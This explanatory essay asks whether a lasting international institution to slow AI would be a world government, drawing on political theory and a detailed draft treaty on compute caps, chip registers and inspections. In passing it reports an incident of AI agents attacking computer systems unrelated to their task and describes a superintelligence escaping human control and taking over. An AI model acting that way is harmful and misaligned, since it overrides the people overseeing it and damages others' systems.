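# Would a lasting global institution for slowing AI be a world government?

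## What is being claimed?

Proposals to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tend to call for an agreement among states, usually with a standing body to monitor it. A slowdown institution is any standing international body or agreement meant to pause, halt or slow that development. None exists yet. Critics say that one strong enough to work worldwide and to last would need a world government or would become one. By "world government" they mean, roughly, a single political authority over the whole world with the powers of a state. Many advocates reply that they want a treaty with inspectors, like those states already use for nuclear and chemical weapons. The two sides disagree about facts, but they also misunderstand each other, because people use "world government" to make at least three different accusations.

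### Why slow AI at all?

Developers train today's leading AI systems by using specialised computer chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody sets these numbers by hand or can reliably tell from them why a model did what it did. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their case for a treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about AI. They believe developers do not know how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem). They think this failure would become irreversible with superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Such an AI, they think, could kill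 everyone on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The argument for slowing AI does not require certainty that AI would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and point out that governments regulate nuclear power strictly over risks hundreds of times less likely. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. People who doubt the extinction risk sometimes still want a slower pace because they worry about mass unemployment, AI-assisted bioweapons or police states with perfect surveillance.

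A newer reason for slowing down is that AI now does much of the work of building AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gives this as one of two things that changed his mind about a slowdown. The other was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but that an extra year or two now would allow a lot of useful safety research.

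The case against slowing AI is also substantial. Delay postpones whatever cures and growth AI would bring. It may also cause problems later. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) describes the worry that chips would keep improving during a stop, so that capabilities would leap when it ended instead of rising gradually.

### Why one country cannot do it alone

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, the next contender would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Amodei more recently gave a similar figure for the American lead, saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). How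 much this matters depends on how much time safety needs. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it needs many years, which is longer than any national lead could cover.

Slowing AI worldwide is a collective action problem because every country might prefer that all of them stop, yet each has a reason to carry on. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) compares this to the problem of tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would like to tax capital properly, but any country that undercuts the rest attracts their money, and decades of effort have not closed the havens down. A country that carried on with AI could gain far more than a tax haven does. Barnett imagines one growing richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

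Treaty advocates dispute that picture of the incentives. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might gamble on a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that the real odds are far worse. It says a leader who expected superintelligence to kill him and his children would have no reason to cheat. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also starts from the premise that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

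Game theorists call these two situations a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating even when everyone else complies. In an assurance game, each player is happy to stop as long as it can check that the others have stopped too. Inspection mostly solves an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating. I suspect much of the disagreement about world government arises because people are picturing different games.

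### Why chips are the usual point of control

Developers make AI more capable in two main ways. They can use more training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model, or they can find methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. People can share methods in papers or carry them in their heads, but somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power the chips that provide compute.

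Very few companies can make AI chips. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the same online supplement, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a key machine for producing high-end ones. That machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. The chips are also unlike ordinary consumer hardware. Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $40,000, and leading companies use thousands of such chips to train one model.

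So a regulator can count chips and cap what their owners do with them. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second at its usual training precision, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach the training limit. The weak point of this approach is algorithmic progress, which keeps lowering the compute that a given capability requires. Barnett's case against a long stop relies heavily on this progress.

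### Pause, halt and slowdown

A pause is a temporary stop, like the six-month one that a 2023 open letter asked AI companies to make. A halt is a stop with no set end. Scher and colleagues want a halt, since their agreement would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A slowdown leaves development running at a reduced pace. Amodei wants a slowdown, and writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

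People use these words loosely. Barnett's "indefinite pause" is a halt, since it means legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. When Anthropic published a post on self-improving AI in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Quartz (2026) described a much weaker proposal, a mechanism that would give developers and governments the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development.

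A short pause can also turn into a long one. Barnett's example is Germany, which suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and ended up phasing it out. He expects the same of AI, because nobody has a way to prove a new system safe, which would make lifting the ban hard to justify. He also gives a counterexample, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted. Still, a critic thinking of decades and an advocate thinking of six months are discussing very different institutions.

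### Where the argument stood in December 2026

By December 2026, summits and legislatures were discussing slowing AI, but no institution had been created to do it. Leaders of several AI companies had called for a slower pace in September. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, found that President Trump was uninterested, that China's foreign ministry dismissed the "fearmongering", and that the science of verification was still immature. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that legislators in Washington and London had bills to ban superintelligence, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the race. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies,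 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had refused to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, although the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauded the hotline and repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied the next day that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

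### Three claims in one phrase

The identity claim is that a slowdown institution would be a world government, whatever its founders called it. The investor Peter Thiel came close to this claim in a 2025 New York Times interview, when he described the demand for global governance of computing power as a demand for a one-world government that controls all the computers. Testing the claim requires a definition of world government and a list of the institution's powers, but no forecast.

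The causal claim is a forecast that the institution could not last without a world government, or that it would grow into one. Barnett makes the first version of the claim, arguing that keeping up a long enough stop would take "a strong regime of global coordination, and probably a world government". He has in mind stops of more than a few decades, calls his conclusion uncertain, and does not accuse advocates of wanting a global police state. He also notes that his claim could support two different objections: that a long halt is infeasible because nobody will create the government it needs, or that it is feasible but would have terrible consequences.

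Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to short, carefully designed pauses, writes in *Pause For Thought* that it is "silly to worry about world dictatorships here", since global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. He and Barnett could both be right, because a halt that needs a world government will end if none appears. Alexander also recounts an exchange about what it means for a treaty to work. The AI researcher Nora Belrose thought that a successful treaty would involve some level of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favours regulation, answered that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding, and that none so far had led to tyranny. A treaty needs much less power to delay superintelligence than to prevent it everywhere.

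The same forecast has been made about continuing to develop AI without a slowdown. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI, meaning AI at human level in all areas, could become a de facto world government if its systems improved fast enough to give it overwhelming power. A critic who makes the causal claim against a slowdown institution therefore has to consider what the AI race might produce without one.

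The political claim is that nations would lose sovereignty because decisions that belong to them would pass to outsiders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a version of this claim at the United Nations in September 2025, when he rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The claim can have force even if the institution has no army or parliament and no prospect of acquiring either.

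In a 2026 essay, Alexander answers critics who had called chip rules a "global panopticon". He retells a Washington insider's complaint that people in technology say only a world dictatorship could enforce a rule, when governments have regulated eggs or milk the same way for fifty years. The comparison is a fair reply on how burdensome the rules would be. It doesn't address the sovereignty complaint, which is about inspectors who answer to a foreign government, because egg inspectors answer to their own country's.

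To separate the claims, suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that caps the size of training runs. Each country lets the other's inspectors into its large data centres and may leave the treaty on six months' notice. Some advocates would accept something close to this. Holly Elmore, an activist with the campaign group PauseAI, thinks even a treaty between these two countries would be an improvement, and Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regime with China the linchpin of the AI Futures Project's proposal.

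The identity claim is false of this treaty on any ordinary meaning of "world government". The treaty binds two states out of nearly two hundred, covers one activity, and lets either party withdraw. The causal claim could still be true of it. Suppose training becomes so cheap within ten years that dozens of countries can exceed the cap. The treaty then either collapses or survives because the United States and China start dictating terms to everyone else. If nothing short of a world government could enforce those terms, the causal claim is true.

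If training stays expensive, the chip supply stays concentrated and the treaty operates without incident for thirty years, the causal claim would be false, but the political claim may still be true. Foreign officials would be walking through American data centres, and an American company that wanted to train a larger model would need a change in rules that Beijing had a say in. Plan A would go further by eventually putting software on the chips that lets either government halt their work at any time. An American senator could object to that software without believing that a world government exists or is on its way.

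## What separates a world government from global or international governance?

A world government would be a state that covered the whole world, so defining it starts with what makes something a state. The standard starting point is sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defined the state by its means rather than its purposes, because states have taken on almost every task at one time or another. He described a state as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" over some territory. Other people may use force too, as when a householder fights off a burglar, but only as far as the state allows.

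About two hundred states claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within their own territory, and nobody holds one over the world. If a state is defined by its means rather than its goals, as Weber argued, then the founders of an institution for slowing AI have to show that it isn't a government by pointing to the powers it lacks, not to the fact that it has only one job.

### What a world state would need

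In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt applied Weber's definition of a state to the whole planet. He guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, because weapons keep growing more destructive and because people and nations will struggle for recognition until a common authority guarantees it. That forecast is contentious, but his list of the changes a world state would require doesn't depend on it.

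To form a world government, countries would have to stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats and treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They would also need a procedure for making binding and legitimate decisions about how to use their combined force. Members of a close military alliance can live in peace and defend one another while each stays sovereign. Once a common procedure decides how they use force, and none may refuse, they become what Wendt calls "local realizations of a larger state".

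Such a state could look unlike any existing government. It would not need an army, since national armies could carry out its orders as long as their commanders did not decide for themselves whether to obey. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and it could reach decisions by wide deliberation without a single leader. The lack of a world army or a world president is therefore weak evidence that an institution is not a world government. Even an institution with no aircraft would have force in the relevant sense if it could order the American and Chinese air forces to destroy an illegal data centre and count on their obedience.

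### Kant's federation and his universal monarchy

Long before Weber, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant distinguished a union of states from a state above states. His *Perpetual Peace* (1795) recommends a federation of free states that would protect one another's freedom and keep their own governments. One of its articles forbids any state to interfere by force with another's constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes his remark that such a federation "does not aim to acquire any power like that of a state". Kant rejected a universal monarchy, in which one power has absorbed the others. He expected it to crush freedom and eventually collapse into anarchy, because laws lose force as a government extends its range.

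Kant thought a world republic of free and equal citizens was the rational ideal, but that nobody could bring one about in the conditions of his time. The federation he proposed was therefore partly a second best, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas reads it as a stage on the way to the republic. Critics can fairly quote Kant's line about "soulless despotism" against a world monarch, but it is weaker evidence that he would have opposed every world authority.

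The American philosopher John Rawls thought any world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. He used the term to mean a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have let an organisation like an idealised United Nations impose sanctions on states that gravely violate human rights, and even intervene by force. He evidently did not think the power to coerce a state was enough to make an organisation a world government.

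Richard Falk, a scholar of international law who also preferred not to have a world government, gave a more detailed list of the minimum requirements for one. States would have to disarm completely and let a third party settle all their disputes under law. There would also have to be a power to make laws for the world, the means to enforce them, and some form of centralised leadership. Wendt would drop at least two of these requirements, since his world state could use national armies and have no leader.

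### Six tests

Definitions of world government differ, but the same features recur, and they give six tests: universal reach without exit, general jurisdiction, law made without each state's consent, direct authority over individuals, force that no state can resist, and the final say over its own powers. A centralised country such as France meets all six within its own borders. The tests leave out legitimacy, which Weber and Wendt both require of a state, because a conqueror who ruled the planet by terror would fail their definition but still be what people who fear a world government have in mind.

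An authority has *universal reach without exit* if it covers every country and none may leave. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer whose 1713 peace plan influenced Rousseau, proposed an irrevocable alliance, but only among the princes of Europe. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but members can leave, as Indonesia did in 1965 before returning the following year. Exit matters to people as well as to states. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, published by the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, objects that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". A researcher who dislikes one country's AI law can move to another, unless the same law applies everywhere.

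*General jurisdiction* is the power to make rules on any subject, or at least on most of what governments deal with, such as crime, schools, land and money. The British Parliament has an unusually complete form of it, because it may legislate on anything. Almost every country is a member of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but the union has no general jurisdiction.

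To make *law without each state's consent*, an authority must be able to bind members that reject the law. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, while a legislature's laws also bind those who voted against them. Ohio must obey an act of Congress even if all of Ohio's representatives opposed it. For an AI agreement, the question would be whether a country that opposed a tighter limit on training still had to observe it.

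The case for *direct authority over individuals* goes back to the American founders. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress had to ask the states for money because it could not tax citizens. In *The Amount of World Organization Necessary and Possible* (1946), the political scientist Leland Goodrich wrote that the difference between the United Nations and a world government was the difference between those Articles and the constitution that replaced them. He thought a world authority would need its own police, courts and taxes, and would work best if it bypassed states and dealt with people. He quoted a warning from *The Federalist*, the essays written in defence of the new constitution, that a government over governments has to use armies where an ordinary government could use magistrates. Penalising a country for an illegal AI data centre, for example,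 is action against a state, while arresting the data centre's owner is authority over an individual.

Whether a central body has *force that no state can resist* depends on its members' strength as well as its own. Einstein, who campaigned for a world government after Hiroshima, wanted it to have sole control of offensive weapons. A world army of a million soldiers could not overpower every state if Russia kept its nuclear missiles. The United States government has such force at home. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers and took command of the Guard, which then enforced the federal policy it had been used to block. Wendt's world state could work through its members' armies in the same way.

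The last test, *the final say over its own powers*, is who decides when an authority and a member disagree about what the authority may do, or when the authority wants to do more. According to Ayusawa in *World Peace Through World Law*, Saint-Pierre's princes would have decided ordinary questions by majority but could have revised their covenant only by unanimity. A prince could therefore have been outvoted many times and still have blocked any change to what the alliance could vote on. Goodrich thought members of the United Nations remained free in most respects to judge their own obligations under its Charter. In the United States, federal courts judge the states' obligations under the Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that Congress could create a national bank, although the Constitution doesn't mention one, and that Maryland could not tax it. But the federal government still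 lacks a complete final say, because a constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states.

As that example suggests, an authority can partly pass a test. Thomas Pogge, a philosopher of global justice, would divide ultimate authority by subject, with states supreme in some areas and a world government supreme in others. Debra Satz, a political philosopher, calls the contrast between sovereign states and a centralised world state "too crude". An institution that passes all or none of the tests is easy to classify, but one that passes only some is difficult. World federalists spent much of the 1940s and 1950s designing such an institution.

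### World government with one job

Lacking general jurisdiction does not settle whether an AI treaty body would be a world government. Nobody proposes that such a body should run schools, but many of the people who campaigned for world government did not want a world government to run them either. *The Politics of World Federation*, a history of their movement, describes its goal as a "constitutionally limited" federal government that would abolish war. In 1949, 111 members of the US House of Representatives co-sponsored a resolution in favour of a world federation with limited powers to keep the peace.

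The World Federalist Movement's founding statement, the *Montreux Declaration* (1947), asks nations to hand over only those powers that relate to world affairs, but those powers are strong. World law would apply directly to individuals, the federation would have its own armed forces and revenue, and nations would keep only the arms they needed for internal policing. The federation would also own and control atomic development and "other scientific discoveries capable of mass destruction". On Scher and colleagues' view of superintelligence, that category would have to include advanced AI.

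People at the time knew that "world government" had two meanings. *World Government*, a 1948 article in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, distinguished "full" world government, as in a draft constitution by a group of Chicago academics, from a limited kind with authority only over specific fields. Its example of the limited kind was the early United States, whose member states guarded their rights and granted the central government only certain powers. Goodrich's definition also allowed for the limited kind. A world government, as he used the term, has effective power "within defined limits", and those limits might be as narrow as atomic energy, the subject of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal.

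The most detailed design came from two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, whose book *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrote the United Nations Charter clause by clause. Baratta says in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that it is generally regarded as "a minimalist plan of world government", and the powers he lists make that label hard to dispute. The institution's main task was to disarm every country over ten years and keep it disarmed. The world's people would elect the General Assembly, which would enact world law. An executive council answerable to that law would replace the Security Council, and the veto would end. A new World Peace Force would eventually be the only armed force on earth. World courts could try individuals who broke the law, including heads of government.

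Of the six tests, the plan fails general jurisdiction and passes most of the others. The Assembly could legislate over the objection of a member state, and no disarmed state could resist the Peace Force. In some political disputes, such as the Israeli-Palestinian one, a tribunal would recommend a settlement, and the Assembly could make it binding by a four-fifths vote. It is less clear whether the plan passes the test of final say. According to Baratta, Clark and Sohn made the charter easier to amend so that the institution's powers could grow.

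It seems reasonable to call the plan a limited world government, meaning a world authority with real powers of law and force, confined to one task such as disarmament. Someone living under it would still pay national taxes, send children to national schools and face national courts for theft, but their country could not fight a war and their president might stand trial abroad. An advocate who says a slowdown institution "would only deal with AI" has shown at most that it would not be a full world government.

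"World government" should not be defined so broadly that it includes the present United Nations. *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, a defence of limited world government, concedes that the United Nations would qualify on a very generous reading of "government". Wendt similarly observes that dropping Weber's monopoly of force from the definition could suggest that a world state already exists. But the United Nations has no monopoly of force and cannot disarm a great power. Critics of AI treaties are plainly warning about something that does not yet exist, and a definition that included the United Nations would make their claim trivially true.

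Narrowness is also less reassuring when the institution can widen its own task. Two bodies might both have authority only over AI training. If one needs every member's signature to acquire a new power, its limits are about as firm as its members' resolve. If the other can vote itself authority over chip factories next year and robotics the year after, its present task is a poor guide to its future one. General jurisdiction and the final say therefore need separate tests.

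Governments once came close to endorsing much of the substance of limited world government. In 1961 American and Soviet negotiators produced the McCloy-Zorin agreement, a framework for general and complete disarmament that included a United Nations peace force and an inspection body not subject to any veto. Baratta blames its failure on the insecurities and nationalism of a world without order, and on the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, which drew attention away from it.

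### Singletons

Writers on advanced AI sometimes call a world under unified control a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

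A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, but a singleton need not be a government. A superintelligent machine could qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans, even if people hardly noticed it from day to day. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows, if it is detailed enough to coordinate all of world society. All of these can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

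The difference matters to the causal claim about slowing AI. If every government and company refrained from building superintelligence because they believed it was suicidal, the slowdown would last without a world government. It would not require a singleton either, since a taboo on one technology does not control taxes or territory. Conversely, a superintelligence that escaped human control and took over would be a singleton, but probably not what Weber would have called a state. So an argument that the world needs, or will end up with, a singleton does not by itself show that it needs, or will end up with, a world government.

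### Governance without a government

Most cross-border coordination involves no world authority. Engineers agree on internet standards, and health ministries share data on epidemics. Global governance is the usual name for the rules, bodies and practices, public and private, that manage world problems without a world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) noted that universities in North America and Europe were routinely advertising for positions in global governance, a phrase few people would have heard a decade earlier.

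The American political scientist James Rosenau supplied much of the thinking behind the distinction between government and governance in *Governance without Government* (1992), a book he edited with Ernst-Otto Czempiel. He argued that governments can carry on in the face of widespread opposition, but governance works only if most of the people it affects, or at least the most powerful of them, accept it. The Commission on Global Governance, an international panel of politicians and other public figures, adopted a similarly broad idea in its 1995 report, *Our Global Neighbourhood*, which included private as well as public ways of managing common affairs. It denied that global governance meant world government.

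Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, has described one way this works in practice. Regulators, judges and police deal directly with their counterparts abroad, sharing information and harmonising their rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of global governance as regulation "without coercion", which she considers more effective than institutions placed above nations. Thomas Weiss, a scholar of the United Nations, however, calls the present voluntary bodies and networks "so obviously inadequate" and doubts that governance can be effective without some institutions that have power over states. Barnett's worry about AI is similar, since a network of cooperative regulators can do a lot among countries that want to cooperate but very little about one that refuses.

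In his 1995 article *What Is Global Governance?*, Lawrence Finkelstein objected that the term seemed to cover virtually anything. He proposed to define it as governing, without sovereign authority, relationships that cross national frontiers. That definition is still broad, but it excludes a world state. One reply to his complaint is that the field really is this varied, and a narrower term would leave out private standards bodies or informal networks that do much of the governing. This is a fair reason to use the term as the name of a subject, but it remains a poor description of any particular proposal, because an advocate who says that AI needs "global governance" might mean a voluntary code for companies or inspectors with the power to close a data centre.

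### Treaties, and power above the state

International governance is narrower, covering the rules and bodies that states create by agreement and that act mainly through states. The idea is old. Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals need a sovereign to keep them in awe, but he did not think that states needed one above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that leagues between commonwealths are lawful and "profitable for the time they last". The treaty imagined earlier between the United States and China, with a training cap and six months' notice to leave, would be international governance because each government would apply the cap to its own companies.

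Some international bodies have supranational authority, which is the power to bind member states, or people within them, without each member's consent to each decision. The European Union has a good deal of it, and the United Nations Security Council has some. This authority still rests on a treaty that states consented to when they joined. But a member government may have to obey a rule it voted against, and people who make the political claim about sovereignty can reasonably object to that even when no world government is in prospect.

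The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks measure the authority of international organisations along two dimensions, delegation and pooling. States delegate when they hand tasks or decisions to an independent body, such as a permanent staff or a court. They pool authority when they decide jointly and give up their individual vetoes.

If twenty countries joined the training cap, they could let a technical staff choose which data centres to inspect and lower the cap as algorithms improve, which would delegate a lot of authority. Setting the cap themselves by a two-thirds vote would pool their authority but delegate little of it. They could also do both, or do neither by keeping a small secretariat and requiring unanimity for every change. Under that last arrangement, algorithmic progress could make a cap obsolete while twenty parliaments were still ratifying its replacement, so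 a lasting agreement would probably need some supranational authority.

That authority could have considerable power and still leave most of the six tests unmet. It would cover only twenty countries, and its staff may be able to lower a training cap but have no police and no power to make rules about anything else. A country that lost the vote could give notice and leave, unless the agreement forbade it and someone had enough force to make it stay.

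## What institutions have been proposed for slowing AI?

Proposals for slowing AI range in strength from a set of principles with nobody to enforce them to a coalition that could order a country to give up its chips. The strongest is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles include numbers and voting rules that most other proposals leave for later, so they show most clearly what a powerful slowdown institution could do.

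### Who would run the strongest version

The agreement would create a coalition open to every country. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would set policy and provide funding. The Council would appoint a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, a staff that tracks chips and drafts technical rules. The Council could act only when all its members agreed, and each member could veto the staff's decisions. More countries could join the Council, but Scher and colleagues want few members with a veto so that the agreement can change quickly.

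Ordinary members would have very little say. They could discuss how the agreement was working at a conference every three years, and they could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore their suggestions and amend the agreement without their consent. Brazil, for example, would have to accept any amendment that the United States and China agreed on. The coalition would therefore have a lot of supranational authority over every member except its two leaders.

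The staff would also have some emergency power. If waiting seemed dangerous, the director-general could immediately lower the cap on training, reduce the number of chips that owners may keep in an unmonitored cluster, or change the limits on research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

The main reward for joining would be access to AI chips. Members could own and buy them under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect the influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly all other countries, with economic sanctions on those that resist. *Summary* (2026), a guide to the agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that members would not themselves have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would have to help with other members' reasonable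 measures, or at least not obstruct them.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It also lets in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

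### Limits on training and chips

The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers in the supervised range would have to report each run in advance, let the coalition's staff examine the code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing before training began. Even a start-up in Lyon training a mid-sized model would need both countries' approval. Runs below 10^22 would not need permission.

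The cap is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of that period, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead and leave a margin for error. The staff could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to the Council's veto.

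The agreement would set a separate rule for models that already exist, banning anyone from using more than 10^23 calculations to train one further. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 calculations. They had published the weights of many of them for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall those copies.

The limit on unmonitored chips, 16 H100s or their equivalent, helps enforce these caps. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach 10^22 calculations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. (The earlier estimate of four years assumes standard precision, whereas theirs assumes a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic.) Someone with one such cluster could therefore secretly do a run that should be supervised, but a banned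 run would take them about two years.

### Chip registers

Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and enter it in a register, with the chips' location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. The member would then update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need the staff's approval and have to give two weeks' notice. A broken chip would count as working until the staff certified its destruction, so that no one could report chips as scrapped and then repair them.

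Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them over the internet, as cloud-computing customers already do.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would leave the smallest until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's own 120-day deadline. Big clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

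For smaller clusters, investigators would rely more on sales records, stings and informants. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A register listing only the chips that owners chose to declare could miss a very large number.

New chips would be easier to track. The coalition would monitor them from the factory until they were installed at a registered site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap the number made each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to leave the agreement and build superintelligence before anyone could respond.

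### Inspecting what the chips do

A register shows where chips are but not what they are doing. The agreement would let owners keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from forbidden training. Inspectors and cameras would stay on site, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Owners would declare what their chips had been computing, and the staff could rerun some of the work to check whether the results matched.

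They could also make forbidden training physically difficult. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that only run one. Connecting chips with slow cables would therefore prevent most large-scale training but still let them run models, which is permitted. If inspectors still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

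Devices built into the chips might eventually allow remote monitoring, or let the Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. Scher and colleagues think reliable versions could take two to five years to develop, so they want people on site first. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledges that harmless AI work can be hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

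Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site that a country has not declared. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and a country could be inspected this way at most 20 times a year. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil.

The two powers would therefore also depend on their own spies and satellites. The coalition's staff would have to give both powers everything they learned, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues also hope for whistleblowers. Members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and companies could not use non-disclosure agreements to silence whistleblowers.

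### Limits on research

The agreement restricts research because algorithmic progress would otherwise gradually weaken the limit on compute. The restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. The coalition's staff would classify each topic as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but members would have to stop anyone from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Research into particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

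Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to its own researchers and penalise those who broke them, so a scientist in Toronto would face Canadian penalties rather than a world court. But American and Chinese officials could interview that scientist, perhaps with a Canadian official in the room, and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. The staff could also monitor where former AI researchers were working. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

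They suggest in a footnote that members might explore extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. That would go much further than the agreement, because an international court could then try a scientist whose own government had declined to prosecute.

### Violators, leavers and the end of the halt

Suppose Japan suspects India of hiding a data centre. India would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If Japan was not satisfied, it could go to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require India to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the agreement calls Protective Actions.

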